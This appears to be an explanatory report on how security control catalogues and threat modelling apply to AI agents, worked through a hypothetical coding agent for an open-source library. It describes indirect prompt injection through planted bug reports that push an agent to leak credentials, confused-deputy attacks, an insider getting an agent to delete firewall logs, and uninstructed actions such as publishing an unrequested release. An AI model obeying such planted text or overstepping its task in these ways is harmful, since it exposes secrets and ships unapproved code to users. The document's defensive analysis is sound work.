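# Security checklists and threat modelling for AI agents: does guidance keep pace?

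## Control catalogues, threat models and AI agents

Organisations secure their computer systems in two main ways. One is to check that each safeguard on a published list, such as a second proof of identity at login, is in place. These lists pass on what others learned from earlier failures. The other is threat modelling, in which engineers ask how a particular system could do harm and choose safeguards based on the answers. This can catch weaknesses unique to that system.

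Control catalogues and threat models are harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages, and carries them out through tools. Both methods were developed for software that does what its programmers wrote. An agent chooses its next step while it runs, and may base that choice on text that a stranger wrote. A catalogue may therefore lack an entry for what goes wrong, and a threat model may leave out an action that nobody expected.

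### How an agent works

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. The scaffolding turns that text into action by running a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out for the company's coding agent, Codex. In outline:

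1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a reply.
3. If the reply calls for a tool, for example a command to run, the scaffolding runs it.
4. The scaffolding adds the tool's result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. If the reply is an ordinary message to the user, the loop ends.

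A single request can take many rounds of this. OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changes along the way, and that its closing message only signals that it has finished. The agent has already acted by the time a person reads that message.

The security problem arises when a tool's result is added to the prompt. That result is often text written by somebody else, such as a web page, an email or the comments in a file. The model processes it and the developer's instructions as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Scaffolding can label the parts, and developers train models to give some labels priority over others, but following that priority is a learned tendency, and training can leave exceptions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that current models enforce no security boundary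 between instructions and data inside a prompt.

Engineers have solved similar problems by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the old telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the form's contents separately. A language model has no such separate channel, which is why an NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection in the way they can stop SQL injection.

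In an indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The attacker is whoever owns or supplies the outside material, as Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic AI Security*, whereas in a direct injection the user types the attack into the system. The user of an agent attacked indirectly may be innocent and may never see the hidden text. Some defences detect such text or train the model to ignore it. An adaptive attack, which is redesigned against the particular defence being tested, is a better test of these defences than a fixed set of attacks, because a real attacker can also redesign.

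The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can get it to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action they record.

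Some failures happen without an attacker. An uninstructed action is a significant action outside an agent's permitted scope that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. CAISI lists this kind of risk separately, as the possibility that an uncompromised model's behaviour threatens a system's security. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts.

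### The vocabulary of security guidance

A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check, such as a pharmacy's locked opioid cabinet to which only two named people hold a key. A control catalogue is a published list of controls meant for many systems, and it becomes a checklist when someone works through it item by item. An overlay selects and adapts the catalogue's controls for one kind of system. If the catalogue were a regulator's rules for every shop that stores dangerous goods, an overlay would be a version for pharmacies that send medicines by post. In the US federal scheme, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three standard selections of security controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay refines such a selection and, by NIST's definition, may be stricter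 or looser than the original.

Threat modelling starts from the system being protected instead of a list of rules. A pharmacist using it would walk through the shop, work out how someone with a forged prescription could leave with opioids, and decide to telephone the doctor before filling any large order. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes this as shifting attention from how a product should work to how someone might abuse it. That description is a little narrow for agents, because a threat model also has to cover harm that nobody intends.

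A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it. A pharmacy's includes the door, the delivery hatch, the telephone and the inbox for electronic prescriptions. NIST's glossary definition also includes the points from which an attacker could extract data. Each tool or data source that a developer connects to an agent, whether a web search or a payment system, adds to the attack surface.

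A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. In the pharmacy it is the counter, where customers hand prescriptions to staff, who check them before acting. In software, Microsoft's examples include the line between the public internet and a private network, and the wall around a container (an isolated environment for running programs). The security author Adam Shostack has dropped the word "trust" because learners got stuck on what it meant. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* distinguishes three meanings of "boundary": a location, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy.

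Six publications, or families of publications, recur in discussions of agent security:

- NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of controls for information systems, with entries that range from limits on access to, since August 2025, NIST's control on finding the root cause of a failed software update.
- The Cybersecurity Framework, also from NIST, sets out broad outcomes, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation.
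- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 offers a voluntary process for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, security among them.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify organisations against it.
- The lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, rank common risks; the one for language-model applications puts prompt injection at the top.
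- MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, collects the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which makes it more of an aid to threat modelling than a checklist.

American documents now use two names for the same technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI, and that earlier documents keep their wording. NIST accordingly renamed its AI overlay project, and on 20 October the page "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). NIST still plans five overlays, two of them for agents. Usage is still mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence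 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments, while California's governor has told state agencies to keep "AI". "SI" also has an older, unrelated meaning in SP 800-53, where it labels the controls on system and information integrity, such as SI-07.

### An example: a coding agent for an open-source library

Suppose the maintainers of an open-source library set a coding agent to work on their bug reports. The agent reads the project's public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can write. It browses documentation on the web, installs packages (bundles of other people's code that the library depends on) and runs commands in a build container. It also holds two credentials, a write token that lets it change the project's repository and a publishing secret that lets it release new versions to the registry from which users install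 the library.

The table lists the data flows and the boundary that each one crosses.

| What moves | From | To | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Maintainer | Prompt | Between a person with authority over the project and the agent |
| Bug reports and comments | Public issue tracker | Prompt | Between the public internet and the project |
| Documentation | Outside websites | Prompt | Between the public internet and the project |
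| Packages | Package registry | Build container | Between other people's code and the project's own environment |
| The full prompt and the reply | Scaffolding, and back | Model provider's servers | Between the project and another company's service |
| Commands | Model's reply | Build container | Between generated text and a machine that executes it |
| Command output | Build container | Prompt | Between whatever ran in the container and the agent's next decision |
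| Code changes, with the write token | Build container | Repository | Between the agent's workspace and the code that maintainers rely on |
| New releases, with the publishing secret | Build container | Package registry | Between the project and everyone who installs the library |

Bug reports, documentation and packages all end up in the prompt or the container, and they come from people whom the maintainers may not know. In the simplest set-up, the container also holds the two credentials, where any program that runs can read them. This arrangement is older than agents, and Shostack + Friends cite the incident at Codecov, a code-testing service, in which an uploader script could both read the secrets in a customer's build pipeline and connect to any address on the internet. Shostack considers blocking outbound connections a fairly simple remedy and thinks that keeping the secrets out of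 reach may be harder. Blocking connections still takes some care with the coding agent, which needs the network to fetch documentation and packages, so the maintainers would have to list the permitted addresses. Their own repository would be on the list, and if it is public, the agent could still expose a secret by writing it into a file there.

The container wall is a boundary in all three of Shostack's senses: it has a location, a policy about what may pass, and an operating system that enforces the policy. The boundary inside the prompt is unusual because it has only the first two. The maintainers can point to the line where a bug report begins and state a policy that the agent should treat the report as information, never as orders, but no system enforces that policy.

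Two things can then go wrong even if the conventional software has no faults. First, a stranger could file a bug report telling the agent to print the container's credentials and send them to an outside address. If the agent complies, it is a confused deputy, exploited through indirect prompt injection. Second, if the agent can't confirm a fix by running the tests, it could publish a new release to see whether the problem goes away. If its task was only to propose fixes, publishing the release is an uninstructed action, and users would receive code that no maintainer had approved.

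### Named, controlled, timely

After one of these failures, maintainers can use three tests to judge whether published guidance could have helped them. Guidance passes the *named* test if it describes the failure, the *controlled* test if it gives a measure that would have prevented or limited the failure, and the *timely* test if it gave that measure before serious incidents occurred. Passing one test is little indication of whether guidance passes the others.

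Guidance can describe a failure without prescribing a safeguard against it. In January 2026 CAISI described models that pursue the wrong objectives with no attacker involved, which covers the unapproved release. It mentioned some measures that organisations have begun to adopt, but it prescribed none and asked the public which ones work. That is reasonable in a request for information, but it leaves the maintainers without a safeguard to put in place.

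A control catalogue can include a useful safeguard without describing the threat it would stop. SP 800-53 Revision 5, the current version, dates from 2020, before anyone was connecting chatbots to build systems. It includes the principle of least privilege, which is to give each account only the access its task requires. Maintainers who applied this strictly would have kept the publishing secret away from an agent whose job is to fix bugs. Neither a planted bug report nor the agent's own initiative could then have led to a release. But maintainers would not have learned from the catalogue that a bug report can act as a command, and they might have seen no reason to treat the agent differently from any other build script.

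*Controlled* is also the test that requires the most judgement, because assessors must consider events that did not occur. Least privilege does not specify how much access a bug-fixing agent needs. One assessor might accept the write token as necessary, while another might allow the agent only to propose changes for a person to merge. Least privilege limits the damage far more under the second reading.

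Guidance can do well on the other two tests and still not be *timely*, which depends on dates. Chhabra and colleagues describe the EchoLeak exploit of mid-2025, which showed that an email with planted instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. NIST opened the web page for its overlay project in July 2025, and in October 2026 the page still listed the two agent overlays as proposals. The finished overlays will therefore arrive after a working exploit of the kind they need to address. Which date should count is debatable, because researchers often demonstrate an attack well before it harms anyone. Guidance published between the demonstration and the first serious harm is late for the researchers, but most of the people who need it still get it in time.

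## How a control catalogue is applied to an agent

NIST has not finished its overlays for agents, so organisations that want to secure an agent with SP 800-53 have to adapt the general catalogue themselves. US federal agencies must use the catalogue. The maintainers of the open-source library are not required to, but they could follow the same process for their coding agent.

### From baseline to evidence

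The maintainers first choose a baseline by rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. The library's code is public, so confidentiality matters mainly for the two credentials. Integrity matters much more, because a corrupted release would reach everyone who installs the library, and the maintainers would struggle to justify a rating below moderate. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists least privilege and input validation in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Maintainers who rated the agent as low-impact, perhaps because it only fixes bugs, would therefore start without two of the controls most relevant to indirect prompt injection.

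Next they tailor the baseline to their system. They drop controls that don't apply and find substitutes for any they can't implement. They can also add enhancements, which are numbered extensions of a control (AC-6(8) is the eighth enhancement of AC-6). Finally, they fill in the blanks that NIST leaves in many of the controls. For example, the input validation control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* has a blank where the organisation lists the inputs it covers. A team used to securing web forms might list the fields on a sign-up page and forget the bug reports, and an assessor who checked only the listed inputs would find nothing wrong.

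An overlay does part of this tailoring in advance for everyone with a similar system. An annotated outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) shows how NIST builds one. Predictive AI means models that forecast or classify, such as one that estimates when a machine will need repair. NIST first maps the attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming the moderate baseline is in place. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case by changing the requirement, filling in a blank or adding to the explanatory discussion.

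All eleven controls in the outline's sample table have additions to the discussion, one also has a blank filled in, and none has a changed requirement. For least privilege, the new discussion clarifies that the minimum set of access rights applies to models and data pipelines as well as to people. This would help a team unsure whether a model counts as a user, but the team still has to decide what the minimum is. The table is only a sample, and NIST asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

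The mapping can only be as complete as the taxonomy behind it. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, with comments open until 18 December. This should help with planted bug reports. But a taxonomy of attacks is a poor starting point for uninstructed actions, which involve no attacker, so anyone writing an agent overlay will need another source for those.

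Once the maintainers have chosen their controls, they implement them and record how they met each one. An assessor then checks the result using the procedures in SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022). An archived NIST page, *assessment cases overview*, lists three methods: examine, interview and test. The assessor examines documents, settings and records, interviews staff, and tests part of the system by operating it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

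The three methods give very different assurance about an agent. An assessor's handbook from O'Reilly suggests checking a control that requires a policy on identification by reading the policy and talking to the people responsible, which is sensible for a policy. A similar check on an agent would show that the maintainers had written rules for it, but not how it behaves. The amount of testing isn't fixed either. NIST's procedures for contractors that hold sensitive government information let the customer set the depth and coverage of an assessment, so two assessors can report on the same requirement after doing very different amounts of work.

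Finally, the maintainers keep the evidence, such as settings, test results and logs, and repeat the assessment periodically. Evidence about an agent can go out of date quickly because it describes one combination of model, standing instructions and tools. The model's provider may replace the model with a new version even when the maintainers change nothing.

### Five controls on the coding agent

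Least privilege (AC-6) limits users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the access that their tasks require. An agent is such a process, so the 2020 wording already covers it. An assessor would accept a list of the agent's credentials with a reason for each, and a test in which the agent's account tries to publish a release and fails. But the agent still needs a way to deliver its fixes, and an attacker who controls the agent could use the write token alone to add a backdoor to the code.

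One enhancement, AC-6(8), comes close to describing a confused deputy. It prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person running it, and NIST explains that this person could otherwise gain the extra privileges indirectly. Read literally, it would still miss the attack on the coding agent, because the maintainers run the agent and have more access than it does. The stranger who filed the bug report gains access without running the agent. NIST also leaves this enhancement out of all three baselines, so the maintainers would have to find and add it themselves.

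AC-6 concerns which permissions the agent should have, and access enforcement (AC-3) requires the system to apply them. An assessor would use the agent's credentials to attempt forbidden actions, such as changing the main branch without approval, and would expect the system to refuse every time. These refusals are strong evidence because conventional software makes the decision, and no prompt can change it. However, the agent could still do harm through actions it is allowed to take, such as exposing a credential by writing it to a public repository.

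A stricter enhancement, AC-3(3), addresses part of this problem through mandatory access control, in which the system restricts what a user or program may do with information after reading it, including passing it to anyone unauthorised. Such a rule could stop the agent from copying a credential into a public file. To enforce it, the system would have to recognise the credential even after the model had split or re-encoded it, which is much harder than recognising an exact copy.

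Input validation (SI-10) requires the organisation to check that inputs are valid. NIST gives the example of a field that takes numbers from 1 to 100, where 387, "abc" and "%K%" are invalid. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells developers in its *Input Validation Introduction* to consider properties such as length, type, range and syntax, and to reject whatever doesn't conform. For a bug report, the assessor would accept a limit on length, a check on the character set and a list of permitted attachments. A report containing a request for the agent to print its credentials would pass all these checks, because it is an ordinary paragraph of English.

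SP 800-53 does warn, in its discussion of SI-10, that a program may interpret data supplied by an attacker as control information, and SI-10(6) requires organisations to prevent such injections. It suggests using an interface that keeps data separate from code, and special characters that mark which text the receiving program should trust. Both work for databases, but a language model has no such separation. SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources, would be more effective. The maintainers could let the agent read only bug reports that one of them had approved, though they would then have to do some of the work they hoped to avoid.

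Least functionality (CM-7) requires an organisation to configure a system for essential capabilities only, and to prohibit or restrict the rest. An assessor would compare the agent's tools with an approved list, check which network services the container can reach, and try to run a program that isn't allowed. A short list of approved functions limits most software to a few actions, but not a coding agent, which needs to run commands to test its fixes. "Run commands" is a single entry on the list, yet it lets the agent write and execute a new program for almost any purpose. A list of approved programs helps little, because a harmful Python script runs inside the approved Python interpreter.

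The container's isolation therefore matters more than the list of tools. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let a program escape, whereas each virtual machine runs its own operating system. An assessor could accept either under CM-7, which doesn't specify how strong the isolation should be.

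Event logging (AU-2) requires the organisation to choose which types of event to record, explain why they are adequate for investigating an incident, and review the choice periodically. An assessor would accept a list of events, such as logins and code changes, with the explanation and a sample of the log. If a planted bug report then led to a malicious change, the log would look normal, as it does for the hijacked procurement agent. A conventional list of events omits the text the agent read just before the change, which an investigator would want to see. The maintainers could log every prompt and tool result, but they would then have to protect a log that may contain credentials. ASD's ACSC also warns that such logs are large and repetitive, which makes the important parts hard to find. Even a good log mostly helps after the damage has occurred.

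### Assumptions that agents break

The five controls leave gaps partly because they rest on assumptions about software that don't hold for agents. One assumption is that the form of an input shows whether it is safe. For example, "Print the environment variables and include them in your reply" could be a reasonable request from a maintainer or an attack from a stranger. Developers routinely print environment variables when they investigate a fault, but these variables often contain credentials. A filter that looks only at the text can't tell whether the input is a request or an attack. The system also needs to know who wrote the sentence and whether that person may see the result.

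Access controls rely on the assumption that an authorised action is an intended one. That assumption is usually reasonable when a person clicks a button, or when a program does what its author wrote. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do but the insider does not. The system would refuse the request if it checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's. This check would not help with an action nobody asked the agent to take, since there may be no one else whose permissions the system could check.

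Organisations also tend to judge permissions once and then leave them in place. AC-6(7) in SP 800-53 requires a review of privileges, but the organisation chooses how often. Even a monthly review would be slow for an agent whose circumstances change within a single task. Before the coding agent opens a public bug report, all the instructions in its prompt come from the maintainers. Afterwards, some may come from an attacker, but the agent's permissions have not changed. ASD's ACSC describes a customer-support agent that relies on permissions granted when it started up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. The agencies recommend deciding whether to allow each request when it is made, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

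The last assumption is that a system will respond to the same input in the same way each time. SI-10(3), for example, requires organisations to verify that a system responds to invalid input in a "predictable and documented manner". A conventional program that rejects an invalid input once will normally reject it again. An agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, as ASD's ACSC points out, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding material varies.

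A short test can miss a failure that a persistent attacker would probably find. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction once in every 100 attempts on average, and attempts are independent. An assessor who tries it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 10), while an attacker who tries it 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100, the assessor would need about 300 attempts without a failure, and the result would apply only to that instruction. A real attacker could change the wording after each attempt. Tests of the agent's permissions don't have this problem, because the package registry always refuses a release from an account without the publishing secret.

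### Two lists written for agents

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published their joint guidance on agents, which contains the procurement and patching examples. It sorts the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices such as poor separation between agents, or permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
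- Behaviour risks include an agent that finds a harmful shortcut to its goal, one that deceives its operators, and one that an attacker manipulates.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The guidance then recommends 108 practices, in separate lists for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Some are much easier for an assessor to check than others. "Isolate agents into enclaves with no write access to logs" is almost a control already, since an assessor can test it by trying to alter a log from inside the enclave. The advice to hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it is also almost a control, and it would have stopped the malicious insider. Other practices are closer to goals, such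 as making sure that the system "correctly interprets intent before execution". That is an unsolved problem, and an assessor would have no clear way to decide whether an organisation had done this.

The guidance doesn't say which of the 108 a team with limited time should do first. Its general advice, which offers some direction, is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations would find the second rule hard to follow. Using the coding agent arguably breaks it as soon as the agent can change code that other people install.

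ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that their recommendations have limits. They write that rules designed for human staff do not always carry over to agents, and that existing evaluations can miss critical problems, to the point where reliable validation is "nearly impossible". They also warn that OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS focus on model weaknesses and may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. Until methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversible actions over efficiency.

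By then, OWASP had published a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025. The agencies include it in their further reading. The examples in the table apply its ten risks to the coding agent.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | A bug report tells the agent to send out its credentials |
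| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The agent uses its web access to upload a secret |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone benefits from the agent's authority | A stranger's request reaches the code through the write token |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, package or other component is malicious | An installed package contains hidden instructions |
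| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied or influenced | The agent runs a script attached to a bug report |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory or sources | A planted note affects how the agent treats later reports |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | A false message tells a release agent that a reviewer approved a change |
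| Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | Other agents build on a faulty fix before anyone notices |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People rely too readily on the agent | A maintainer merges a harmful change because the agent's summary is convincing |
| Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | The agent publishes a release that nobody requested |

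OWASP gives preventive measures for each entry and recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. This is a useful extension of least privilege, because two agents can have identical permissions while one acts alone and the other waits for approval. But "Rogue Agents" is a risk, so an organisation cannot comply with it as it can with a control such as AC-3. The OWASP list is better for identifying what might go wrong, and the maintainers would still need to turn each relevant entry into a safeguard that someone can check.

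### The case for catalogues

Unlike a list of risks, a control catalogue gives every organisation the same baseline to start from, so a small team doesn't have to work out for itself that it needs separate accounts or tested backups. A baseline also lets outsiders compare systems. If the maintainers say that their agent meets the moderate baseline, a company that depends on the library knows roughly what they mean and can ask for the evidence. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, told NIST that secure-by-design principles should serve as a core baseline for agents because developers can build them into engineering, purchasing and operations. It added that no single control guarantees security.

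Some controls also limit damage whatever its cause, which helps when nobody can list all the causes. Examples are keeping the publishing secret away from the agent and non-persistence (SI-14), which requires an organisation to start chosen components from a known state and shut them down after use or at regular intervals. According to NIST, periodic refreshes mean that organisations don't first have to determine whether a compromise has occurred. The maintainers could delete the build container after each bug fix and create a clean one for the next. This would remove anything an attacker had planted in the old container, along with any unwanted change the agent had made there by itself. Another control that suits today's agents well, although it predates them, is the enhancement SI-7(16), which limits how long a program may run without supervision.

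Research on conventional systems gives some support to the idea that a short list of controls can be worthwhile. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme has five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and prompt software updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), by Jose Such and colleagues, assessed how 200 known vulnerabilities, all exploitable over the internet with readily available tools, would affect the networks of small and medium-sized firms with and without these controls. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of the vulnerabilities. This result supports using them on the conventional parts of an agent system, including the container and the repository. It offers much less reassurance about prompt injection, which requires no known software flaw and can succeed on a fully updated machine.

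In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues audited three American standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. They assumed that an organisation followed each standard to the letter, as a checklist, and found 148 security problems that would remain. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations, judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected three. The experts might not have confirmed the same proportion of the other 99, and the problems varied in severity. Even so, the study shows that systems with no AI in them can comply perfectly with a standard and still have real weaknesses.

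Stevens and colleagues also found that there was no clear process for reporting a flaw in a compliance standard. A researcher who finds a bug in a program can usually tell its developer, who can issue a patch. If someone found that SI-10 lets planted instructions through, the weakness would be in the requirement itself, and every organisation that follows it would share that weakness.

The two studies are compatible. Basic controls stop many common attacks, and organisations go wrong when they treat a completed list as proof that nothing important remains to be addressed. The coding agent's maintainers could reasonably trust an assessor's finding that the agent's account cannot publish releases, but they should put much less weight on a finding that its inputs are "valid".

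### Extending existing frameworks or writing new ones

In May 2026 CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5), which covers the responses to its January request. Respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats and that security worries are slowing their adoption. They also largely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

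Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, read the same filings, which included more than 80 substantive comments, and found that the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks instead of building a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, were among those who wanted agent-specific additions to documents such as SP 800-53 and the AI Risk Management Framework. ASD's ACSC and its partners agree, arguing that agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many ordinary threats, so a separate discipline would make it harder to apply proven methods consistently.

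Some smaller respondents disagreed. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete", arguing that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. The organisation wants behavioural safety to be a separate security domain. Piller (2026), in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, argues that perimeter-based controls are structurally insufficient for agents that work across time, services and chains of delegation. Piller, who runs the company Experiential AGI, proposes starting from the relationship between person and machine.

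The number of filings on each side is weak evidence about who is right. Many respondents are large companies that already have staff and products organised around the existing frameworks, and a new one would cost them money. Extending the existing frameworks can also favour particular firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies are promoting their own designs for giving agents verifiable identities, and whichever design NIST adopts could become a barrier for competitors. They expect even voluntary guidance to become nearly compulsory once courts, insurers and government purchasers treat it as the measure of reasonable care. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned against guidance written as if everyone had the resources of a giant cloud company.

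The two camps are closer than they sound, because "extending" a framework can mean anything from adding a paragraph to NIST's discussion of least privilege, as in the sample overlay, to writing controls that SP 800-53 has never had. Several respondents who favour extension want something substantial. In the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise, Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argue for at least one layer of enforcement that sits outside the model and gives the same answer every time. A catalogue could easily include such a requirement, and an assessor could test it.

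The objection from The Box Commons is harder to meet because SP 800-53 would need checkable controls for behaviour. Some are easy to write, such as "The agent may propose a release but only a maintainer may publish it", which existing controls can enforce through permissions. But no assessor can yet verify a control such as "The agent does not pursue its goal in ways its operator would reject", even though it describes what people want. A new framework would face the same difficulty, so the case for extending SP 800-53 is stronger, provided that the additions go beyond explanatory notes and a passing assessment is not treated as assurance about behaviour the assessor could not test.

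Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed this by adding to the existing frameworks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, with references to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout. It also defines a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. The following month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported on a meeting of more than 400 participants and listed updates to the general incident-response guidelines and new resources for model developers as future work.

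## How threat modelling is applied to an agent

The maintainers can start a threat model of the coding agent from the table of its nine data flows and their knowledge of the build container, which holds a write token and a publishing secret. They already know of two failures that a good method should find. A stranger could obtain the publishing secret through a bug report, and the agent could publish a release that nobody asked for. Real analysts don't know the failures in advance, so the test of a method is whether it would lead someone who hadn't thought of them to find them.

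### STRIDE over a data-flow diagram

Kohnfelder and Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access one shouldn't have).

An analyst usually applies these categories to a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries the data crosses. The maintainers' table holds the same information. In one common version, the analyst considers all six categories for each data flow and writes down every threat that seems real and where in the system it arises. The team then chooses safeguards for these threats.

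Nine flows times six categories gives 54 questions, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly with the system. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scan of an agent with five tools that found 169 data flows, which would give 1,014 questions. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with the lack of a built-in way to rank the results.

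Five of the maintainers' 54 questions directly concern the path from a public bug report to the publishing secret, and each has an answer that is both true and reassuring.

| Data flow | Category | Question | Reassuring answer | What the answer overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports to prompt | Spoofing | Could a stranger's text pass for a maintainer's instruction? | The tracker shows who wrote each report | The model may follow the text whoever wrote it |
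| Bug reports to prompt | Elevation of privilege | Could a stranger gain the agent's access by writing here? | Strangers can only post comments | The agent may act on a comment using its own access |
| Commands to container | Elevation of privilege | Could a command do more than the bug fix requires? | Commands run only inside the container | The publishing secret is in the container too |
| Command output to prompt | Information disclosure | Could the output contain a secret? | Only the agent reads it | The agent can copy it into a public file |
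| New releases to registry | Spoofing | Could someone else publish as the project? | The registry demands the publishing secret | Anyone with a copy of the secret passes the check |

A reviewer who accepted the five reassuring answers would conclude that the system is sound. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes the same problem in a review of a company's AI assistant. Every component passes because mailbox access is authenticated, retrieved documents are filtered, and the tools are on an approved list. An attack like EchoLeak still succeeds, because it uses each component as its designers intended. Schneider proposes applying the categories to a whole attack path. For the coding agent, that means also asking whether a stranger's bug report could lead to a release, a question that spans several flows.

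The maintainers' table also has no row for traffic from the container to an arbitrary outside address, because they never planned any. The 54 questions therefore don't cover the simplest way to send out the secret. Beyer considers STRIDE's dependence on the quality of the diagram another weakness. The maintainers could reduce this dependence by drawing every connection that the container's network settings permit, as well as those they intend the agent to use.

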